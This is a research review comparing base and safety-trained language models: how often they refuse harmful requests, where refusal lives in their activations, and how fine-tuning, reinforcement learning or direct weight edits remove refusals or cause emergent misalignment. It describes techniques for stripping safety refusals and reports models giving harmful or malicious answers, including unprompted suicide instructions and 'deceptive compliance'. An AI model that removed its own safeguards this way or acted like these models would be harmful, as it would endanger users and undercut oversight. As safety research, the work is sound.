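The base and aligned checkpoints should come from the same model family, ideally with the aligned one trained from that base model. Under identical fine-tuning settings, the average EMERGE result ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Differences this large between model families could easily hide any effect of the starting checkpoint. They may not reflect how the models were aligned, since Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of the Qwen model because of its unusual architecture.

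Both checkpoints should then receive the same data in the same chat format for the same number of training steps. Training for equal steps can conflict with limits on incoherence. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Wang and colleagues generally used the latest checkpoint that stayed within their incoherence limits, so the models they compared could have had different amounts of training. This avoids scoring incoherent models, but a difference between models could then come from either the starting point or the length of training. Measuring both models at several points during training would allow comparisons at equal steps and at equal coherence.

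A benign-data control shows how much of the change comes from fine-tuning of any kind. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second set of models on the same prompts with good answers. The average misalignment result was −0.023 across all the controls and 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers, so the content of the answers was responsible for most of the effect. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, which reached 0.275 after training on secure code, a control that did not reuse the original prompts.

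This design would be awkward to copy for helpful-only training. A control with the same prompts and good answers would pair harmful requests with refusals. That is safety training, which would probably change a base model far more than an aligned one. Harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers would make a more neutral control.

Finally, the researcher should repeat each run with several random seeds, which determine, for example, the order of the training examples. Wang and colleagues used three seeds for each of their supervised fine-tunes on advice. Domingues and colleagues used only one, and acknowledge that their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. A small gap between two starting checkpoints could therefore disappear or reverse with different seeds.

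## Do base models refuse before safety training?

Many base models refuse harmful requests, at least when the prompt presents the request as part of a conversation with an assistant. The refusal rate depends heavily on the model and the prompt, and in tests since 2024 it has ranged from 13% to 97.5%. Helpful-only fine-tuning that starts from a base model may therefore have refusals to remove, even if the model has had no safety training.

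### Two claims from 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues state in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that base models do not refuse harmful requests, reasoning that these models don't follow instructions at all. But they also found that base models already contain the refusal direction.

To find this direction in a chat model, they ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations. They then subtracted one average from the other:

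$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They repeated this at different layers and token positions and kept the direction that controlled refusals best. Adding it to the activations made chat models refuse even harmless requests, such as one to list the benefits of yoga.

Arditi and colleagues then ran four chat models and their base versions on a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions. They measured how closely each model's activations aligned with the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the activations aligned closely for harmful instructions and weakly for harmless ones. They conclude that safety training uses a direction that pretraining has already produced.

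As the team acknowledges, the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, so the finding doesn't show that base models refuse. A model that predicts crime novels and court reports probably needs to represent harm, even if it never refuses a request.

Later in 2024, a second team tested refusals directly by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model built from each. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%.

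The second team also changed the base models' activations. When they added a refusal direction, taken from either the base or the chat version, the base models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests. They also tried removing the direction from each activation $a$:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Here $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the formula subtracts the part of the activation that points along it. This subtraction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. The result is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that refusal in these two models depends on the direction.

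### Why the claims differ

Differences in scoring explain little of the disagreement. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and the second team looked for similar phrases at the start of the response.

The prompts differed much more. Arditi and colleagues gave their base models the bare instruction followed by a line break. The second team used chat formats. Qwen's base model worked with the unmodified Qwen chat format, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the team gave it a modified format that labelled the responder as an assistant. For LLaMA 1, the team used the format of Vicuna, a chat model built from it, but left out Vicuna's opening description of a helpful and polite assistant.

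An assistant label changes what a base model should predict. The burglary question on its own could come from a novel or a forum, but when it is followed by "Assistant:", the likely next text is an assistant's reply, and assistants often decline such requests. An informal follow-up on Pythia-12B, an older base model, suggests that the prompt can matter a lot. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant, and 100% when Vicuna's description came first.

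The two claims are therefore largely compatible. Arditi and colleagues measured activations in their experiment on base models, and their remark about refusals describes models given a question with no conversation around it. But the teams also used different models, so the prompt format may not explain the whole difference.

Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Many of Pythia's refusals were what the second team calls "incompetent refusals", in which a model says that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. These responses contain typical refusal phrases but may have nothing to do with harm.

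The 48% figure is the share of prompts that led to a refusal when the second team took the most likely token at every step. Each model therefore gave one fixed response to each prompt. With normal sampling, a model could refuse more or less often.

### Did base models learn refusals from chatbots?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted many of its responses online, including refusals. Base models trained on later web data could have learned to refuse by imitating those refusals. This seems plausible for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, whose refusals often sounded like a chat model's.

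LLaMA 1's web data predate ChatGPT, but the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia, whose training data are older still, also refused some. Chatbot transcripts therefore can't be the only source of refusals in base models.

However, LLaMA 1 refused differently from the newer models. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralistic. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop the LLaMA 1 base model from refusing. Vicuna stopped refusing when its own refusal direction was removed, but not when the base model's was. Chat training may have changed how this model refuses, whereas in Qwen and Gemma it seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

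We can't tell from this comparison how much chatbot text contributes to refusals in newer models. It could explain the pattern if it gave the newer base models a chat-style way of refusing. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and it differed from the others in many ways besides its exposure to ChatGPT.

Developers also add assistant-like text to pretraining deliberately, so leaked transcripts are not its only source. For Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, Alibaba included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could make refusals more common relative to harmful answers. Some researchers go further and design pretraining to produce safe behaviour, as in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). Base models therefore differ widely in their exposure to refusals.

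A direct test of the contamination hypothesis would train the same model twice, once with chatbot refusals in the data and once without. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on reasoning, using Olmo-3-7B, a base model with openly published training data. The model solved far more maths problems than usual when its response began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". "Okay" also opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in its mid-training data, which the model sees late in pretraining.

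The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the mid-training. With "Chicken" supplied as the opening word, the resulting model solved 37.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. So even an arbitrary word can trigger a behaviour if the training data link the two.

Removing the old link was harder. After the edit, the probability that the model would produce the "Okay" opening by itself fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when the researchers supplied that opening, the model still solved 38.3% of the problems. They suggest the effect survived because the model had learned it before mid-training. If refusals work similarly, removing chatbot text from the last part of pretraining could make a model refuse less often without erasing the behaviour.

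### Tests from 2026

Wang, Dravid and colleagues also tested how the opening of a response affects refusals in Olmo-3-7B. When they started the response with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When they started it with "Okay,", the model refused less and gave more harmful answers. But the reasoning cue made refusals more selective and closer to those of the model's post-trained versions, even though it also contains "Okay", preceded by a full stop and a blank line. The team links the different openings to different types of training data.

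A base model's refusal rate therefore depends both on how it tends to begin and on what it does after each beginning. For a request $x$ and possible openings $c$,

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a model begins 30% of its responses with an apologetic opening and refuses in 90% of those. It begins the other 70% with a neutral opening and refuses in 10% of those, so its overall refusal rate is 34%. If fine-tuning reduces the apologetic opening to 5% of responses, the refusal rate falls to 14%. The model would still refuse 90% of the time after that opening, so a prompt that brought the opening back would also bring back most of the refusals.

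Other recent tests confirm that base models refuse, though some tests use older models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B on a set of harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports rates of 97.5% for a Qwen base model, 47.5% for a LLaMA model and 29.5% for a Ministral model on a different set of 200 requests.

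Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of each base model that produce its refusals. Without changing the weights, they searched the feed-forward layers for a small set of units, which they call a refusal circuit. The goal was for the model to refuse when all the other feed-forward units were switched off, and to comply when only the circuit was switched off.

The circuits contained less than 1% of the units. On harmful requests not used in the search, each circuit refused every time, and the rest of the model never refused. On another test set, switching off the circuit in Llama-3-8B raised the share of requests that produced harmful answers from 48% to 91%. Switching off the same number of random units had a much smaller effect.

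These results suggest that something in the base models causes their refusals, but the circuits are harder to interpret. The search explicitly favoured units whose removal led to compliance, so it may have partly created the clean division it found. A circuit that refused everything would also score 100% on a test containing only harmful requests. When the team repeated the search on a single checkpoint, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 26% on average, so there is probably no unique set of "refusal units" that a developer could delete.

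### Training on responses alone

Experiments by An and colleagues show how easily fine-tuning can bring out refusals that a base model has some tendency to produce. Their method, response tuning, fine-tunes the model on responses alone, as described in the last section.

For comparison, An and colleagues also trained models with the requests left in. The table shows how often both kinds of model, when trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, refused harmful requests on average across four test sets. The team added the refusals to sets of 1,000 ordinary responses from three published datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA.

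| Training data | No refusals added | 100 added | 200 added | 500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, requests and responses | 38% | 82% | 88% | 91% |
| Alpaca, responses only | 39% | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Dolly, requests and responses | 22% | 87% | 91% | 92% |
| Dolly, responses only | 43% | 64% | 76% | 71% |
| LIMA, requests and responses | 26% | 72% | 80% | 77% |
| LIMA, responses only | 38% | 56% | 72% | 85% |

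Seeing the requests during training helped, especially when there were few refusals. Even a model that had not seen the requests could partly distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones. With 200 refusals added to the Dolly responses, the refusal rate rose by 33 percentage points on harmful requests and by 14 points on harmless questions with similar wording. The model must have learned from pretraining which kinds of request are likely to be refused, although it applied this knowledge imperfectly.

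The column with no added refusals is the most relevant to helpful-only training. These models still refused 22% to 43% of the harmful requests. Across all four base models in the study, the range was 13% to 43%. Some of the ordinary responses may have been refusals, particularly in Alpaca, whose responses came from GPT-4. This is less likely to explain the results for Dolly, because human annotators wrote its responses.

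The rates could also include some confused responses, because An and colleagues' judge counts a response as a refusal if it makes no attempt to provide the requested information.

One test set pairs harmful questions with harmless ones that have similar wording, which helps to separate refusal from confusion. After training on Dolly responses alone, with no refusals added, the Llama model refused 49% of the harmful questions and 12% of the harmless ones. General confusion would be unlikely to produce such a large gap. Gemma-2-9B, trained on responses from the same source, refused 13% of the harmful questions and 11% of the harmless ones, so the large gap doesn't appear in every fine-tuned model.

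### Removing refusals from the training data

A base model may already refuse some requests before any fine-tuning. Removing every refusal from the fine-tuning data avoids teaching the model to refuse, but training it on ordinary helpful answers is unlikely to change how it responds to harmful requests.

This could partly explain the 28.8% refusal rate that Ko and colleagues' model still had after supervised training on filtered data. That rate falls within the range An and colleagues measured for the same base model with no refusals added. But the two teams used different prompts and judges, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

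Filtering refusals out of training data is also difficult because models can learn to refuse from explanations of harm alone. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on ordinary instructions and 256 responses to safety-related prompts. In one version of the data, they deleted statements such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help" and kept only the explanations of why the request was harmful. The Llama and Mistral models trained on these explanations still complied with just 2% to 6% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 2% for those trained on the full responses.

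The Llama model trained on explanations responded to a question about how to blow up a house by saying that this was illegal and dangerous, and it gave no instructions. A filter that searches for apologies would leave such responses in a helpful-only dataset. Kim and Kim's experiment shows that removing the wording of a refusal can leave most of its effect intact. It doesn't measure how much the base models would have refused without this training, since the explanations still trained them to withhold help.

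A developer can reduce both problems by training the model to comply with harmful requests, or by making refusals less likely, as Ko and colleagues did in their preference stage. But unless the developer tests the base model before fine-tuning, they can't tell whether any remaining refusals came from pretraining or the fine-tuning data.

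## What happens to refusals when an aligned model is trained further?

Further training can remove almost all of an aligned model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate to "near 0%" with little loss of ability on benchmarks. The base models in the previous section still refused at least 13% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on data with no added refusals, although the models and prompts were different.

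OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini also kept refusing in some domains, despite having had no safety training. Wang and colleagues report that in those domains it was often easier to jailbreak (to get past its refusals with a specially written prompt) than the ordinary o3-mini, so its remaining refusals were probably weaker. The helpful-only o3-mini differs from gpt-oss in too many ways for comparing them to test the effect of the starting checkpoint.

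### Three ways to remove refusals

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of making two openly published aligned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comply with harmful requests. The first was supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded responses for violating a safety policy. In the third, the researchers edited the weights directly, without training, to stop the model from using its refusal direction.

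All three methods made the models comply with harmful requests. GPT-4o mini graded the responses from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. On two sets of harmful requests, the original Qwen model averaged 1.04 and 1.60, while its altered versions averaged between 4.59 and 4.98. The Llama results were similar. The methods would have looked interchangeable if only compliance had been measured.

Other tests separated them clearly. The table gives scores in percent for school maths, programming and truthfulness.

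| | Qwen maths | Qwen programming | Qwen truthfulness | Llama maths | Llama programming | Llama truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3 | 85.4 | 62.9 | 84.6 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 84.1 | 60.0 | 81.5 | 68.9 | 45.0 |
| Direct edit | 69.4 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 84.2 | 66.5 | 50.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.1 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 41.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning did by far the most damage. Reinforcement learning had almost no side effects in Qwen, but it lowered Llama's scores by 10 points on truthfulness and 15 on a test of social bias.

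Kabir and Tiganj also had the models assess harmful requests instead of answering them. Each model rated how badly a request violated safety policy, how firmly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. The models altered by reinforcement learning gave much the same ratings as the originals, so they would rate a request as one to refuse but answer it when asked directly. The ratings collapsed after supervised fine-tuning. Among the edited models, Llama rated requests almost as the original did, while Qwen was somewhat worse at it than the original.

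In a related test, the researchers added an instruction to consider whether a safe assistant should refuse. The average harmfulness of the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 4.99 to 1.53, close to that of the original, and that of the Llama model fell from 4.98 to 2.56. The same instruction barely affected the supervised models (4.54 to 4.29 for Qwen, 4.83 to 4.78 for Llama). If this carries over to helpful-only models, one made with reinforcement learning could start refusing again whenever a prompt mentions safety, which would be a problem in a dangerous-capability test.

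This study's result may not carry over fully to helpful-only fine-tuning, because its judge gave higher rewards to responses that violated the policy more strongly, while a developer building a helpful-only model would want to reward useful answers.

### Does supervised training do broader damage?

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's internals broadly, while reinforcement learning leaves most of the original safety representation in place and changes how the model uses it. They ran the original and altered models on the same prompts and compared activations layer by layer. The models altered by reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals and diverged mainly in the later layers, while those altered by supervised fine-tuning diverged throughout.

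They also tried to repair the altered models. Let $v$ be the original model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let $\alpha$ be the amount of an activation $h$ that points along it. The repair changes only that amount:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{original}} - \alpha)\,v$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the activation has the same component along the refusal direction as in the original model. This kind of repair restored many refusals in the edited models and some in those trained with reinforcement learning. It had almost no effect on the models trained with supervised learning.

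These results show that the supervised models had changed the most, but not that supervised fine-tuning has to work this way. A Llama model that fails every programming task and more than 99% of school maths problems has suffered general damage, and it might do badly at rating anything, including harmful requests. Both training methods used only 64 prompts, and Kabir and Tiganj don't report the learning rate or the number of passes for the supervised runs, so overly aggressive training could explain much of the drift. A supervised run on harmless examples with the same settings would have helped rule this out.

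There is also direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning can do less damage to a model's abilities. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on 300 harmful examples, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones frozen. The model then complied with 97% of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, up from 25%, while its score on the same programming test fell only from 37.2% to 31.1%. The two teams ran the test differently, as the unequal starting scores suggest, but this six-point loss is much smaller than the other study's drop to zero.

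### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers the burglary question may only have stopped refusing harmful requests, or it may also have stopped distinguishing them from harmless ones, such as the question about red wine on a shirt. Tian and colleagues tested whether models still made this distinction by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. They recorded activations at the last token of each of 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests and trained the probe to tell the two groups apart.

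They scored the probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In all three models probed, the AUC in the late layers stayed above 0.97 after harmful fine-tuning, even though the models now complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful cybersecurity requests.

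The change was at the start of the response. The team added up the probabilities of 22 typical refusal openings. Across five models, the total fell from 0.52–0.92 before harmful fine-tuning to 0.03–0.07 afterwards.

It makes sense that the information about harm survives. Arditi and colleagues found that base models already have it, and there is no obvious reason why training a model to answer harmful requests would remove it, since the model still has to represent what a request is about in order to answer.

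Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each checkpoint, so a high AUC shows that the information is still there, though possibly in a different form. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by an average of 54° across the five models, and by 72° in Llama-3.2-3B. A direction that has turned by 54° has only 59% of its length along the original, and one that has turned by 72° has only 31%. This might help explain why Kabir and Tiganj couldn't repair their supervised models by pushing along the original direction. But they used a refusal direction rather than a harmfulness direction, so the two measurements aren't equivalent.

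A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Kabir and Tiganj's rating test comes closer to measuring use, and their supervised models failed it. A model could therefore pass the probe test but fail the rating test. Before concluding that fine-tuning had destroyed a model's recognition of harm, a researcher would want to see the model fail both tests but pass other rating tasks of similar difficulty.

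Tian and colleagues also found deceptive compliance, which first-token tests tend to miss, after fine-tuning a Qwen coding model on harmful code. The model still gave refusal openings a probability of at least 0.3 on all 110 requests in one test, but 83 of its responses went on to provide harmful content, including 22 of the 32 for which that probability was above 0.9.

Harmful fine-tuning also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Across the five models, the average refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 59%. So the models could still refuse, but their refusals no longer depended much on whether a request was harmful. A helpful-only model that refused this many harmless requests would be of little use.

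### Removing refusals on one subject

A developer might want to remove refusals on only one subject, for instance so that a medical chatbot will discuss medication. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tried this with two aligned models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. They collected each model's refusals on one subject and trained the model to make those refusals less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. They did this separately for cybersecurity and for a category they call safety, then measured refusal rates in seven domains, which the table gives in percent.

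| Domain | Mistral original | Mistral, cybersecurity removed | Mistral, safety removed | Qwen original | Qwen, cybersecurity removed | Qwen, safety removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 | 100 | 95 | 62 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 17 | 35 | 25 | 7 |
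| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 42 | 42 | 33 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 | 32 | 32 | 25 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals mostly affected only those refusals, although Mistral's refusals on safety also fell by 30 points. Removing safety refusals affected almost every kind of refusal. Afterwards, both models refused cybersecurity requests less often than the safety requests the training had targeted.

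However, "safety" is a broad subject. Mushtaq and colleagues took those prompts from several general collections of harmful requests, so some spread was to be expected. Their analysis of Mistral's activations also suggests that safety is broad. Before any refusals were removed, the safety direction overlapped with those for all the other subjects, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mostly with the one for safety. This overlap matched the pattern of spread, but with only two subjects to compare, the match could be a coincidence.

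The other two studies also found that compliance spreads easily to harms outside the training data. Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to train each model on eight prompts from a single category of harm. The models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harmfulness across 16 categories, and the main exception was the model trained on privacy prompts. Tian and colleagues found that general harmful examples weakened a coding model's refusals of malicious code even more than harmful coding examples did.

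This spread is convenient for anyone building a helpful-only model, because the training data don't have to cover every subject the model might refuse, but it is a problem for the developer of the medical chatbot. Mushtaq and colleagues partly contained it by mixing in refusals from the other domains. With that addition, Mistral refused 70% of cybersecurity requests after training removed its safety refusals, slightly more than it did originally. Its refusal rate on bias recovered only to 57%, compared with 97% in the original model.

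### Is spreading compliance the same as malice?

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals, so "spreading compliance" would be a better name for what they found. A refusal rate can't detect malice, such as answering the question about the shirt with advice meant to ruin the shirt, because no model should refuse that question.

Even within the seven domains, a lower refusal rate doesn't show how the model answered. The bias questions, for example, concern religion, and a model that stops refusing them lowers its refusal rate equally whether its answers are prejudiced or fair.

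The helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues tested was compliant without being generally malicious, but it never had safety training, so the result doesn't show whether removing refusals from an aligned model is equally harmless. Kabir and Tiganj provide a little evidence on this. They gave their models personality questionnaires, including one designed to measure manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits in people. The supervised models' answers changed the most overall, and reinforcement learning shifted Llama's answers about these traits. Such answers are only a rough guide to behaviour, and the researchers treat them as descriptions of how a model responds to standard prompts.

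### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody intends it to. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five aligned models on each of five ordinary tasks, such as writing database queries and summarising chats. They then asked each model 700 harmful questions and measured how often it gave a harmful answer.

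| Model | Before | Lowest after fine-tuning | Highest after fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.6% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.7% | 9.6% | 21.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 2.4% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 3.7% |

Yang and colleagues highlight increases from 11.7% to 21.3% in Mistral and from 2.4% to 4.7% in Qwen. Each is the worst of five results for that model, and both come from training the models to write computer commands. With 700 questions, the standard error of Mistral's increase is about 2 percentage points, so a rise of nearly 10 points is unlikely to be noise. Qwen's increase of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 1 point, which is less convincing, especially since it was picked as the largest of five. Gemma and the two Llama models hardly changed, and Mistral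 became slightly safer after training to detect toxic prompts.

Harmful examples had a much larger effect. When the team mixed 1,500 of them into the same datasets, 24 of the 25 fine-tuned models gave harmful answers more than 50% of the time. *RefusalGuard* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems weakened safety substantially, but less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

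Other aligned models have lost their refusals far more easily. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that models that had almost never given harmful answers did so for as many as 85.7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. The models still worked, as their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

Guo and colleagues traced the change through the layers of one model. At each layer $\ell$, they converted the activations into scores $z_\ell$ for the possible first tokens of the response. They then compared the best score among a set of refusal tokens $R$ with the best among a set of compliance tokens $C$:

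$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(t)$$

The margin $m_\ell$ is positive when the refusal score exceeds the compliance score. In the aligned model, the margin became positive near the final layer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive. Swapping the final layer's activations between the two versions of the model had a larger effect on which response scored higher than swapping those of any other layer.

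If the refusal signal is still present but outweighed, refusals should be easy to restore. Training on a few safety examples restored them, and starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase reduced harmful compliance by 50% without further training. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found that models retained information about harm even after harmful fine-tuning made them stop refusing.

It is less clear why Guo and colleagues' models lost their refusals so much more easily than Yang and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues used assistants released by large developers, who had probably trained them to refuse more thoroughly, while Guo and colleagues used checkpoints aligned for the study with supervised examples or preference training. The teams also used different training settings, harmful questions and judges. But even among Yang and colleagues' five models, some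 lost refusals and others didn't, so aligned checkpoints can respond quite differently to the same fine-tuning.

Whether a model keeps its refusals also depends on which harmless examples it is trained on. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that fine-tuning released Llama and Qwen assistants on ordinary clean data largely preserved their refusals, but that training a model to answer harmless requests it had previously refused could make it comply with harmful ones as well. Developers who only want to reduce an assistant's needless refusals should therefore retest it on harmful requests after training.

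## Does earlier safety training change emergent misalignment?

Safety training might make a model less likely to become misaligned when it is later trained on bad examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by giving the same kinds of bad training to safety-trained models and to helpful-only versions of them. After supervised fine-tuning, the two versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned, but after reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version of o3-mini was substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version.

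All four of these models were already assistants, so neither experiment tests what happens when training starts from a base model. A later study of openly published models allows a rough comparison between the two starting points, but the direction of the difference varies by model family.

### Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice

For the supervised experiment, the OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o then answered each question correctly, in an obviously wrong way and in a subtly wrong way. In one example, a user reports frequent nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends taking a daily aspirin beforehand. The team also prepared sets of secure and insecure code.

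The researchers trained separate copies of the ordinary and helpful-only GPT-4o on each dataset, updating all the weights. Bad advice on any of the eight subjects made both versions broadly misaligned, while good advice did not. Insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because training on obvious errors led to more absurd responses, which the grader discards.

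Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training did not meaningfully increase or decrease misalignment in this experiment. The two versions also gave nearly the same kinds of misaligned answers.

However, this result may only apply to strongly harmful data. Training on 6,000 answers that are all wrong could overwhelm any protection from safety training. In another experiment, a health dataset with only 25% wrong answers caused mild misalignment. Training both versions on a similar mixture would be a more sensitive test of whether the starting model matters.

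### Where the 7% came from

The helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% for misalignment before the team trained it on any bad advice. In about half of the misaligned responses, the model answered a user's harmless question about a personal problem by recommending suicide, with detailed instructions. Most of the others were either unrequested lists of insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

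These failures resemble answers that helpful-only training had rewarded the model for giving on request. Wang and colleagues think the model learned to give such answers to users who wanted them, and then also gave them to users who didn't. If they are right, helpful-only training can cause misalignment by itself, although in this case the misalignment was limited to a few narrow areas.

The helpful-only model's misalignment score rose from 7% to as much as three times that level when the team fine-tuned it further on harmless answers written by people, or on examples of cheating at programming tests. The new failures were mostly of the same narrow types. Ordinary GPT-4o scored 0% after training on the cheating examples and, with the team's limits on incoherence applied, below 1% after training on the human-written answers.

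So the starting model did matter in supervised fine-tuning when the data were less harmful than deliberately bad advice. The team doesn't know whether other slightly misaligned models would respond the same way.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers

The reinforcement learning experiment compared o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a helpful-only version that had gone through similar post-training without the safety data. The models answered questions about health, law and car maintenance, or wrote code. OpenAI's o1 model graded the responses and gave higher rewards to less accurate advice or more vulnerable code. Other copies of the models received rewards for accurate advice and secure code.

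Both versions of o3-mini scored 0% for misalignment before this training. Rewarding bad answers made the models significantly misaligned in many of the subjects, and the effect was substantially stronger in the helpful-only version. Models rewarded for good answers never became misaligned.

The four subjects aren't equally useful for comparison, though. When the team rewarded the ordinary o3-mini for bad health advice, the run collapsed. The model never earned high rewards or showed any misalignment, so the team picked a checkpoint arbitrarily. That checkpoint's score of zero reflects the failed training, so it isn't evidence that the model learned to give bad health advice without becoming malicious. Safety training might have caused the failure by making dangerous health advice too rare to reward, but a technical problem with the run could also explain it.

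The choice of checkpoints may have exaggerated the difference in the other subjects. The team used the last checkpoint within their limits on invalid responses, one of which counts refusals. A safety-trained model that refuses many test questions could exceed this limit sooner, and the team would then measure it after less training. The paper is inconsistent about whether a checkpoint had to satisfy both limits (main text) or only one (appendix).

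The team's scoring would tend to have the opposite effect, because it discards refusals, which can raise the misalignment score of a model that refuses often. Publishing the number of training steps, the refusal rate and the misalignment score together would show which effect was larger.

Random variation could also explain part of the gap. The team repeated the supervised runs on advice with three seeds, but their description of the reinforcement learning doesn't mention repeated runs. However, the difference appeared in more than one subject, so chance in a single run is a less likely cause.

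### Does it matter who writes the responses?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model may matter more when a model learns from its own responses (on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning) than when it learns from responses it is given (off-policy training, such as their supervised fine-tuning). This explanation is reasonable because reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of responses the starting model could already produce.

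The two models' equal scores of 0% don't rule out the team's explanation, because a small test can miss differences in rare behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model gives malicious answers 0.1% of the time and another gives them 0.001% of the time. In a test of 440 responses, both would most likely score 0%. If training then multiplied the odds of a malicious answer by 200, the first model would give one about 17% of the time and the second about 0.2% of the time. However, rewarding bad car advice wouldn't necessarily increase malice by the same factor in both models.

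The larger problem is that the supervised experiments used GPT-4o, while the reinforcement learning experiments used o3-mini, which reasons before answering. The helpful-only versions also differed, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o's to answer everything, whereas o3-mini's was trained without the safety data and still refused some requests. Any of these differences could have changed how much the starting checkpoint mattered.

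Another explanation is that the starting model matters more when the training signal is weak. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model every word of a bad answer, while reinforcement learning only scores the answers the model writes. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, misalignment appears after far fewer steps of supervised fine-tuning than of reinforcement learning. This explanation also fits the results for harmless human-written data and cheating examples, where the starting model mattered even though the training was off-policy.

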